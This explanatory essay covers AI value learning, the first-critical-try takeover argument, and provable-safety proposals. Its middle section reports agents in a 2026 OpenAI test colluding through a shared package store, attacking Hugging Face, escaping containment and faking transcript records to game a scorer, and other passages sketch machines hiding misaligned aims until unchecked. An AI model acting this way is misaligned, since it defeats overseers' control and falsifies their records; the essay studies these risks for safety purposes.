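Suppose one pharmacist is unsure whether a patient's choices or his health should come first, and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that choices should. A second pharmacist has no such doubts and cares about both, giving choices a weight of 0.6 and health 0.4. A confused man tells each of them that he refuses to take his heart tablets.

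| Action | Worth if choices come first | Worth if health comes first | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his refusal | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Insist on the tablets | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Phone his daughter | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both pharmacists phone the daughter. Suppose a long talk with a philosopher would convince the first pharmacist that choices come first. A machine that knew this could serve her better by accepting the man's refusal. No such talk would change the second pharmacist's mind, so for her the machine should keep phoning the daughter. The two women need different help even though they have behaved identically.

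One reply is that they won't behave identically for long. The doubtful pharmacist will look for advice when she can, and a machine that talks to her could present the philosopher's argument and see what she does. It might also predict her reaction from what else it knows about her. These methods would work for doubts that available information can resolve, but not when nobody has thought of the relevant argument yet or when a new kind of drug raises a question nobody has faced.

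Her reaction may also depend on how the machine asks the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of questions changed what people reported about their own values. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational in a well-known decision puzzle after a researcher argued for one answer. If the pharmacist's future values depend on which argument she hears first, her past behaviour can't reveal what those values will be, and a machine that brings her the arguments would partly be choosing them for her.

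### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity about a person's values is not a problem if every reward function that fits her behaviour makes the same acts best. Skalse and Abate showed that this holds if she really follows the common model of human behaviour. Unlimited data then determine her reward function up to potential shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. All the remaining reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order, so a machine could pick any of them and the best policy would be the same as under her true reward function.

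We learn less about a person's values if they always act perfectly. Their behaviour shows which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank. If a pharmacist always gives the best of three drugs, her records don't show which is second best. A machine that isn't licensed to dispense the best drug would need to know which of the other two to give.

These results hold only while the machine acts in the environment it learned from. Suppose the wholesaler starts refilling the shelf every morning, whether or not anyone orders. The pharmacist who wants a full shelf stops ordering, because an order now lowers her reward by 1 and brings her nothing, but the pharmacist who likes ordering continues. A machine that had learned the second pharmacist's rewards would order boxes nobody needs.

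Potential shaping alone would not cause this error. If the machine applied the formula to a shelf that is full without an order, it would give that outcome a score of 1.5, higher than the 0.5 for ordering. But the machine has never seen a shelf refill itself, so its records are consistent with any score for that outcome, including 0.

Skalse and Abate proved that the data can't guarantee that a small change in the environment will do only a little damage. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where the distance is small exactly when pursuing one function would lose little by the standards of the other. If the probabilities of the outcomes that actions lead to change even slightly, the reward functions that fit the data include some that are the maximum distance apart. The same is true if the discount changes slightly, as long as actions affect what happens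 next. According to a lemma in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learned reward may take any value for an action whose consequences have changed.

Suppose a treatment works half the time. A bizarre reward function could take a sensible one and add a million for each success and subtract a million for each failure. The expected bonus is zero, so both functions predict the same behaviour. But if the success rate rises to 51 per cent, the expected bonus becomes 20,000, and a machine with the bizarre function would give the treatment to everybody.

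The theorems are about the worst reward function that fits the data, and a real learning algorithm might never choose it. A designer could also forbid stakes of a million, but she would then be assuming something about what people want that she did not learn from their behaviour.

### Watching people in more than one environment

If a change of environment exposes the ambiguity, a machine that watches people through such changes might be able to remove it. In the shelf example, suppose the machine doesn't know the worth of a full shelf, x, or the cost of an order, c. In the common human model, the log odds that the pharmacist orders are βx − c. With β at 0.5, she orders on 62 per cent of days, which gives

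0.5x − c = 0.5.

One solution is x = 3 and c = 1, the pharmacist who wants a full shelf. Another is x = 0 and c = −0.5, the one who likes ordering. Then she hears that the shop will probably close soon, so tomorrow counts for less and β falls to 0.1. She now orders on only 33 per cent of days, which gives

0.1x − c = −0.7.

Only x = 3 and c = 1 solve both equations. The pharmacist who likes ordering would have kept ordering on 62 per cent of days.

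Cao and colleagues proved the general result that a machine can recover a reward function up to a constant if it observes behaviour driven by that function under two discount rates, or in two environments that differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that environments differ enough when no potential shaping, apart from trivial cases, is consistent with the behaviour in both.

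The method is sensitive to small errors when the two settings are similar. If β had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.49, the machine would have to multiply the difference between the two log odds by 100 to find x. An error of 0.03 in one of them would then shift its estimate by 3, the entire value of a full shelf. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem also assumes that rewards depend on the situation and the action but not on what follows. This assumption rules out the million-unit bet.

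Amin and Singh imagined an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. She first has the person choose between paired states and keeps the preferred one from each pair, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in a similar way. For each remaining state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. Because she can test many states at once, about 30 experiments would be enough to measure the value the person places on each of 1,000 states, to within a thousandth of the range from worst to best.

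In a pharmacy, this would mean making someone choose, for real patients, between a guaranteed rash and a gamble between perfect health and death. Amin and Singh accept that such control is unrealistic, and they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Their simulations show that a single maze can reveal little about the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 10, the best method that used only one maze got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5 on average.

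Assistance games don't avoid the problem just because the person is trying to teach. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity remains in the game proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues because it takes place in a single environment, and suggests combining the game with several tasks. Other kinds of evidence might also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity remains when people compare whole courses of action. One reason for this analysis is that one source of data may fill gaps left by another.

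None of these methods overcomes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Amin and Singh's theorem assumes that the person always acts optimally, and the theorem by Cao and colleagues assumes that the person's mistakes follow a known formula. Without an assumption of this kind, observing the pharmacist in more environments does not rule out the hypothesis that she wants patients harmed and acts against her own wishes, because that hypothesis can still explain all her behaviour.

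### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot establish. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

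A few weak assumptions would greatly narrow the possible explanations in the Friday example. If people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, we can rule out that the pharmacist secretly wants to poison patients, or that she longs to check prescriptions only on Fridays. If people care about something, she isn't acting from empty habit. If they usually care more about results than about performing particular acts on particular weekdays, the most likely remaining explanation is that she wants her patients to be safe and gets tired.

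The machine still has to decide how much of the skipped check was fatigue. Stronger assumptions could settle this, but they are more likely to be false. The common human model, for example, treats mistakes as random, so a pharmacist who makes the same mistake every Friday will mislead a machine that relies on it. Some researchers instead write particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Others have tried to learn the human model from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that this approach faces significant practical challenges.

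Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that evolution can provide a neutral source of assumptions. The proposal treats a bias as a sensible use of a limited brain in the conditions our ancestors lived in, so that a machine could work backwards from those conditions to what people want. The two researchers think this would be extremely hard, and they reject the premise that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A couple who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about their own aims.

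People judge one another's values from behaviour every day. A colleague who notices the pharmacist's missed checks will think she is tired, and will hardly consider that she might be trying, and failing, to poison patients. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to the colleague's brain as much as to a computer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation.

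This is partly encouraging, because it means that people already have usable assumptions. But nobody has managed to write them down. Judging whether someone has made a mistake may be like recognising a face, which people do easily but find very hard to describe as a procedure.

The machine could ask the pharmacist, who might say that she was tired. But her answer is also behaviour, and a machine that treats it as sincere, and as better evidence of her values than the missed check, is making a normative assumption too. Most of us would believe her, and the assumption is probably a good one in this case, but it is less reliable when people don't notice their own biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is common.

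A guarantee for value learning therefore needs at least one premise about people that no record of their behaviour could confirm. This limits how far testing can support a guarantee, but doesn't make one impossible. Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as his paper with Abate, writes that nobody will realistically be able to eliminate the ambiguity completely, except possibly in very narrow domains. Dispensing drugs may be narrow enough for pharmacists to agree on which explanations of a missed check to take seriously.

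In broader domains, people's assumptions begin to differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A machine that learned from one group how to interpret behaviour might attribute values to the other group that its members would not recognise.

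## The case that one misaligned act could be fatal

A machine that has misread people's values may do little harm if somebody notices in time. If a dispensing machine gives lorry drivers hay fever tablets that make them drowsy, complaints reach the pharmacist and she corrects it. An error is irreversible if nobody can undo its harm or compensate for it. Killing a patient would be irreversible, but the pharmacist could still learn from it and protect the next patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI fear that a powerful enough AI system could make an error that kills everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

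Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods of building AI lead to this outcome. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI concluded that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's argument is about the "first critical try", the first time people run a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Engineers can learn a great deal from weaker systems first, but they can't learn from a fatal mistake with the strong one. He thinks most of the danger comes from being unable to retry after such a mistake, and that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

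He does not ask for a guarantee, and has written that he would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He objects that current methods offer no significant chance that anyone survives.

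The argument has four premises, one of which is that the system has enough power to make one misaligned act fatal. Yudkowsky thinks a highly intelligent system would have that power if it had almost any way of affecting the world. In his example, a machine emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins, which form the first parts of a microscopic factory. This premise is the most speculative of the four, and nobody can test it safely.

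The argument also assumes that the harm is irreversible, which is true if everyone is dead, and that nobody corrects the system in time. A machine that expects people to interfere has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky thinks building only weak systems would not remove the danger, because he expects about five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. He therefore thinks somebody must use a powerful system to stop the others, and that a system able to do this is already dangerous.

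The last premise is that the conditions in which a system is tested differ from those in which a misaligned act could be fatal. Engineers train a system by letting it act and then adjusting it, which they can't do with acts that would kill them. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over. But greater ability brings new options. A dispensing machine that can only fill bottles has never had the chance to hide a mistake by altering the stock records, so ten years of good service don't show what it would do if it had access to those records.

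Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that critical tries of some kind are common. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting that it contains no deadly poison, and wouldn't survive to learn from being wrong. The bet is good because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is cause for alarm only if there is some reason to think that failure is reasonably likely.

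Carlsmith, a philosopher, adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that have lower stakes but are similar enough to the real ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about testing. Practice with AI systems would teach people less if the systems were trying to hide their motives.

He connects the critical try to the moment AI systems gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. AI systems could gain this advantage in four ways.

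| Who has the advantage | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One system | It tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems that can coordinate | They agree to take over together | Deny them private channels, and rely less on AI to restrain AI |
| Many systems, over a short period | They seek power separately at about the same time | Very hard to prevent once such systems are everywhere |
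| Many systems, over a long period | They seek power separately, one after another | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever has such an advantage. He is less hopeful about preventing groups of systems from having one, because people may need other superintelligent systems to restrain a superintelligent one, and those systems might coordinate. People might not know when a critical try was happening. If they survived one, a more powerful system could lead to another.

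Some critics reply that AI systems have become more capable in steps, so developers will make many attempts at alignment, each providing evidence about the next, before any system can overpower humanity. This is a good reply if the last step is like the earlier ones, but gaining a decisive advantage might change how the system behaves, which would make the earlier evidence a poor guide.

### A slip and a wrong aim

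A fatal act could come from a machine that is nearly always good or from one whose aims were wrong all along. Suppose one dispensing machine has the same aims as the pharmacist but confuses two drugs with similar names once in a million prescriptions. Another machine's only aim is to increase the shop's takings. It fills every prescription correctly while the pharmacist is checking, because she would replace it if it didn't. Once it controls the orders, the records and the prices, it begins selling people drugs they don't need.

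The pharmacist can estimate how often the first machine makes mistakes, and a second check on each bottle will catch most of them. After a mistake, the machine goes back to filling prescriptions properly. The second machine may score better than the first on her tests, but its past error rate is weak evidence of how it will behave in future. That depends on whether it ever gets a chance to do something it prefers to behaving well. If it does, it keeps misbehaving and tries to stop her from interfering.

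Yudkowsky is mainly worried about machines of the second kind. But even a machine with the right aims could be too dangerous if it acted often enough and any single act could be fatal.

### How rare a fatal error would have to be

Suppose a system takes n consequential acts, each with a probability p of being a fatal error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

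If an AI performs a million acts a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a fatal error, the chance of a fatal error on the first day is 63 per cent. The chance of getting through a week without one is less than 1 in 1,000. A lower error rate would improve these odds, but the AI would perform about 3.65 billion acts in ten years.

| Probability that an act is fatal | Chance of a fatal error in a day | Chance in ten years |
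|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.001% | 3.6% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.4% |

To keep the ten-year chance below 1 per cent, the error rate must be below about 3 in a trillion. Testing can't establish a rate this low, because people would need to see more than a trillion acts without a fatal error, by the same reasoning the pharmacist applied to her 3,000 test prescriptions. At a million acts a day, that would take about 3,000 years.

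Großmann likewise argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough for a system that people use millions of times. However, the figures in the table apply only if each act could kill everyone. A dispensing machine's worst mistake might kill one patient, and people already accept some risk of that from human pharmacists. The number of acts a day that could kill everyone depends on how much power people give AI systems, and may currently be zero.

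Assuming independence can make the danger look too large. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 possible designs have no fatal flaw, and the remaining one makes an average of one fatal error per 1,000 acts. The average error rate across all the designs is still one in a million. But if people choose one design at random and use it everywhere, the chance of a fatal error is 0.1 per cent on the first day and still 0.1 per cent after ten years, because a flawed design would almost certainly have failed on the first day.

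A machine with the wrong aims resembles this example because the main uncertainty is whether its designers got the aims right, and the answer is the same however many times the machine acts. But such a machine might also wait for a good opportunity, so people would learn much less from a safe first day.

Assuming independence can also make the danger look too small. Suppose a fatal act must get past three monitors, each of which misses one such act in 1,000. If the monitors fail independently, one such act in a billion gets past all three, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, one in 1,000 does. Dung and Mai (2025) examine this problem for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Any technique may fail under some conditions, so many researchers favour defence in depth, which means using several at once. This adds little protection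 if all the techniques fail under the same conditions.

The error rate may also change over time. Großmann notes that a system that copies itself can spread one failure to many copies, and that competition may favour systems that are good at persisting over those that are well aligned. But people also investigate accidents and fix their causes, which should lower the rate as long as the accidents are survivable.

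### Whether slightly wrong values are enough

The argument is more worrying if a machine's values must be exactly right. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, meaning a future shaped by slightly wrong values could lose almost everything people care about. This claim is most plausible for a machine that pursues its values to an extreme.

Suppose a pharmacy has ten staff hours a day to divide between filling prescriptions and advising patients. The pharmacist measures the day's value by multiplying the hours spent filling prescriptions by the hours spent advising patients. The machine that plans the day counts only the hours spent filling prescriptions.

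| Hours of filling | Hours of advice | Machine's score | Worth to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first, the machine raises its score by making the day better for her. After the midpoint, each increase in its score makes the day worse for her, and at the maximum the day is worthless. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed a general model of this kind, in which a person cares about several features of the world, the features compete for limited resources, and the machine's objective leaves some out. They worked out the conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely makes the result arbitrarily bad for the person. They also showed that the person can do better by updating the objective as the machine works, which she can do only while she can still correct the machine.

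People's own values may be fragile in this way. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two would probably agree about almost every painkiller in a pharmacy. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

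Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), doubts that small differences between a machine's values and human values are so dangerous. People probably differ somewhat in their values even after long reflection, so there is a range of human values, and a machine's values might fall inside it or close by. Grace also points out that programs that generate pictures of faces usually include the nose, even though nobody gave them a complete description of a face.

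The comparison with faces gives some reason to think machines can learn something complicated. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a machine searches for the outcome that scores highest, because a program that generates faces is meant to produce ordinary ones. Grace accepts that a machine maximising a utility function would, for many such functions, soon have an interest in controlling everything. Much therefore depends on whether advanced AI systems will maximise utility functions.

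Carlsmith thinks an AI can be safe without having exactly the right goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, he accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless world under extreme optimisation. He also thinks that even a machine with exactly the right long-term goals might take over, since control would help it achieve them. He concludes that people should aim for machines that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error.

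Such a machine would judge acts as well as outcomes. Suppose a machine could prevent five lies next week by telling the pharmacist one lie today. It would tell the lie if it wanted as few lies as possible, but not if it simply refused to lie. A machine that refuses to lie could have a rather strange idea of honesty and still be safe, as long as it refuses the dangerous options it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs, which may be reliable enough to use even though certain altered pictures fool it that wouldn't fool a person.

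Carlsmith also questions the step from wanting power to seizing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the machine a reason to take over, but it may have stronger reasons not to. It may be content with what it can get by permitted means, object to the methods required, or fear the consequences of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore these reasons only if taking over would have almost no downside for the machine, and Carlsmith doesn't think that will be true of the first systems capable of doing useful safety research.

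Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in his proposal. People will want some machines to pursue difficult, long-term goals, and rules against certain acts get in the way. If the pharmacist tells a machine to raise sales and never to lie, it may print leaflets that are true but misleading. If she forbids those leaflets, it may just switch to another bad method that her rules don't mention. If the machine has an unusual idea of honesty, its behaviour in a new situation is also harder to predict. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

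### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test in which some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed signs of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned part of the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

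The agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained it in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. The investigators found faked records of commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, although these fakes were small.

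The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also lacked records of some of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it omits nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

Anthropic also disclosed breaches by its own models in 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the research organisation METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

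Together, these incidents show that current agents sometimes exceed their authority. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The attack also shows how wrong it can be to assume that agents act independently of one another. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent, which recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued partly because it saw "peers doing it". Carlsmith recommends keeping AI systems from communicating as one defence against a joint takeover, but these agents got around that restriction using a tool that OpenAI had given them to install software.

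Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was struck that agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. She expects that, within six months, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She thinks those agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, and might eventually control AI development. The July agents did not attempt such a plan.

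People who are less worried can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test. Before the July attack, Carlsmith wrote that AI systems usually misbehaved in pursuit of understandable goals, such as completing a task, and that nobody had yet seen an especially worrying case of a system going rogue for a strange goal of its own. The attack mostly fits that description, except that the agents were also willing to help one another. Impossible tasks and a shared software store also contributed, and engineers can fix both. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

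People survived, investigated and learned from the attack, so it was not a critical try. This supports the view that there will be warnings before a fatal failure. But it is weak evidence about a system that could overpower everyone, because none of these agents could. Nobody would be left to record a fatal failure, so people would see only survivable incidents in the record whether or not a fatal one was coming.

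The two sides therefore disagree most about whether the next warning will be as easy to see. In July, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden much better if they had tried, and she isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear.

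## The case for proving safety against a written specification

People who can't be sure what a machine is aiming for can still try to prove limits on what it does. The dose check at the dispensing hatch is a small proof of this kind, and it holds whatever the machine behind it learned from the pharmacist. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such proofs to powerful AI systems. The paper treats assistance games as one possible source of specifications, and Stuart Russell is one of its 17 authors, so the two positions overlap.

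The paper argues that testing can't provide enough assurance for systems that could do great harm. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's model for progress is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers developed that theory while bridges were collapsing, and Yudkowsky worries that AI developers won't get the same chance to learn from failures.

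### The three parts of a guarantee

A guaranteed safe system combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next. It can return a single probability distribution, or a set of them when engineers don't know the odds. The specification gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 in a given world model, such as the probability that no patient overdoses. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds this score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a range people have agreed to accept.

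The earlier dose check let a customer collect 1,000 mg of paracetamol five times in a day. To prevent this kind of overdose, an engineer has to describe the patient as well as the machine. Her world model might make three assumptions:

- Patients get paracetamol only from this machine.
- They swallow each dose within 12 hours of collecting it, or never.
- The machine recognises each patient and releases exactly what its program orders.

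The specification is that no patient swallows more than 4,000 mg in any 24 hours. The proof must cover every pattern of tablet-taking that fits the model's assumptions, and the model doesn't assign probabilities to these patterns.

The learned policy can propose any dose. The program adds the proposed dose to everything the patient has collected in the previous 36 hours. It releases the dose if the total is at most 4,000 mg, and otherwise calls the pharmacist.

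We can prove that this works by considering any 24-hour period. The patient must have collected every dose she swallowed in that period either during it or in the 12 hours before, a span of 36 hours. When the program released the last dose in that span, it counted all the others, so the total released was at most 4,000 mg, and she cannot have swallowed more than that in the 24 hours.

The certificate consists of the assumptions, the program, the specification and this proof. Anyone who accepts the assumptions can conclude that no proposal from the learned policy will lead to what the specification defines as an overdose. The proof doesn't show that the patient got the right drug, or that 4,000 mg is safe for someone with liver disease.

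The engineer can make the guarantee cover more kinds of behaviour, but the machine then becomes less useful.

| What the model allows patients to do | Most that the machine can release to one patient |
|---|---|
| Take each dose at once | 4,000 mg in any 24 hours |
| Save doses for up to 12 hours | 4,000 mg in any 36 hours |
| Save doses for up to 12 hours and take up to 2,000 mg a day from elsewhere | 2,000 mg in any 36 hours |
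| Save doses indefinitely | 4,000 mg in total, ever |
| Take up to 4,000 mg a day from elsewhere | Nothing |

Critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can find a model that is both cautious and useful in open-ended settings, while supporters reply that a model can be reliable without being exact.

The assumption about the machine's hardware will sometimes be false. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

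(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the shop fills 200 prescriptions a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of an error in each. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least 99.98 per cent for a day and about 93 per cent for a year. The real probabilities may be higher, because many errors would be harmless.

The paper also recommends watching for signs that the world model is wrong. If a patient mentions that she buys paracetamol at the supermarket, the machine should stop relying on its certificate. But shutting down isn't always safe, since a car's controller can't just switch off on a motorway and a diabetic patient may urgently need insulin. The system therefore needs a trustworthy backup, which in a pharmacy could be the pharmacist.

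### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The rankings are separate, so level 3 for one part is not equivalent to level 3 for another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
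| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
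| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
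| 9 | | | A reliable upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Our paracetamol certificate has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier, and its world model is level 3 if pharmacists have audited it. The original dose check needs almost no world model, because it only limits what the program orders.

The paper classes only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong. Levels 0 to 5 provide no bound on the probability of failure, and levels 6 and 7 guarantee full coverage only in the limit. Even levels 9 and 10 usually provide a bound on the probability of failure rather than certainty. They provide certainty only when that bound is zero, and this still depends on the world model being right.

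A level 7 specification would require people to write down all their values, which is the problem this approach is meant to avoid. Much simpler specifications could still prevent disasters. The paper suggests DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

Specifications are much harder to write when they have to cover harm in general, and an imperfect measure can fail when a system optimises it strongly, as the pharmacy planner's did. The paper therefore requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that once it has kept everyone below 4,000 mg, for example, it gains nothing by optimising further.

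The paper also offers a definition of harm as a starting point. An act causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different act would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a machine gives a dying man a painkiller that leaves him at 0.3 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, when another drug would have left him at 0.4. The machine has harmed him if the default is the care he could normally expect (0.4), but not if it is his condition before treatment (0.2). Someone must choose the default, and that choice is a normative assumption like those Armstrong and Mindermann described.

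### The argument that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can.

The main tool in this proposal is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof that it will meet a specification when run. Secure hardware checks the proof and does not run the program if the proof is missing or wrong. The AI in Yudkowsky's example could not get its DNA made, because the synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. The chips in the data centre would also not run an uncertified AI.

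Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One program that checks proofs in the standard foundations of mathematics is only 300 lines long. People would keep control of the specifications and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs people finally run will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn those methods into ordinary code.

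Tegmark and Omohundro base the word "only" on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every possible world consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A safety property that has no proof must therefore fail in at least one of those worlds. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, there must be a way to violate the property, and that a powerful AI may find it.

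This is correct for a complete description of a finite machine, because checking every state would be a proof. But a machine with just 100 bytes of memory has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible states, so even if it is safe, the proof might be too long for anyone to find. If the description is incomplete, we can conclude even less from the lack of a proof. For example, an engineer who can't assume that patients get paracetamol only from the machine can't prove that nobody will overdose, but that doesn't mean anybody will.

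The argument is more persuasive when a capable adversary is looking for flaws. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without a proof, but reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. An adversary could also attack the hardware that checks the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro list sensors and tamper detectors with their own proofs among the unsolved problems.

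### Keeping many hypotheses about the world

An engineer may not know which world model to trust. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that keeps many models and blocks an action if a plausible one predicts too much harm. The guardrail needs data that carry information about harm, but not a written definition of it.

They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. If it instead adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may forbid almost everything. The guardrail therefore ignores pessimists whose theories fit the evidence badly enough. It updates the probability of each theory by Bayes' rule:

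P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The main theorem doesn't require observations to be independent. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Let P\* be the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. If α < δP\*, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

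true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The theorem holds because the true theory generated the data, so the data are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δP\* is at most δ. As long as it doesn't, the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate can't be lower than the true theory's.

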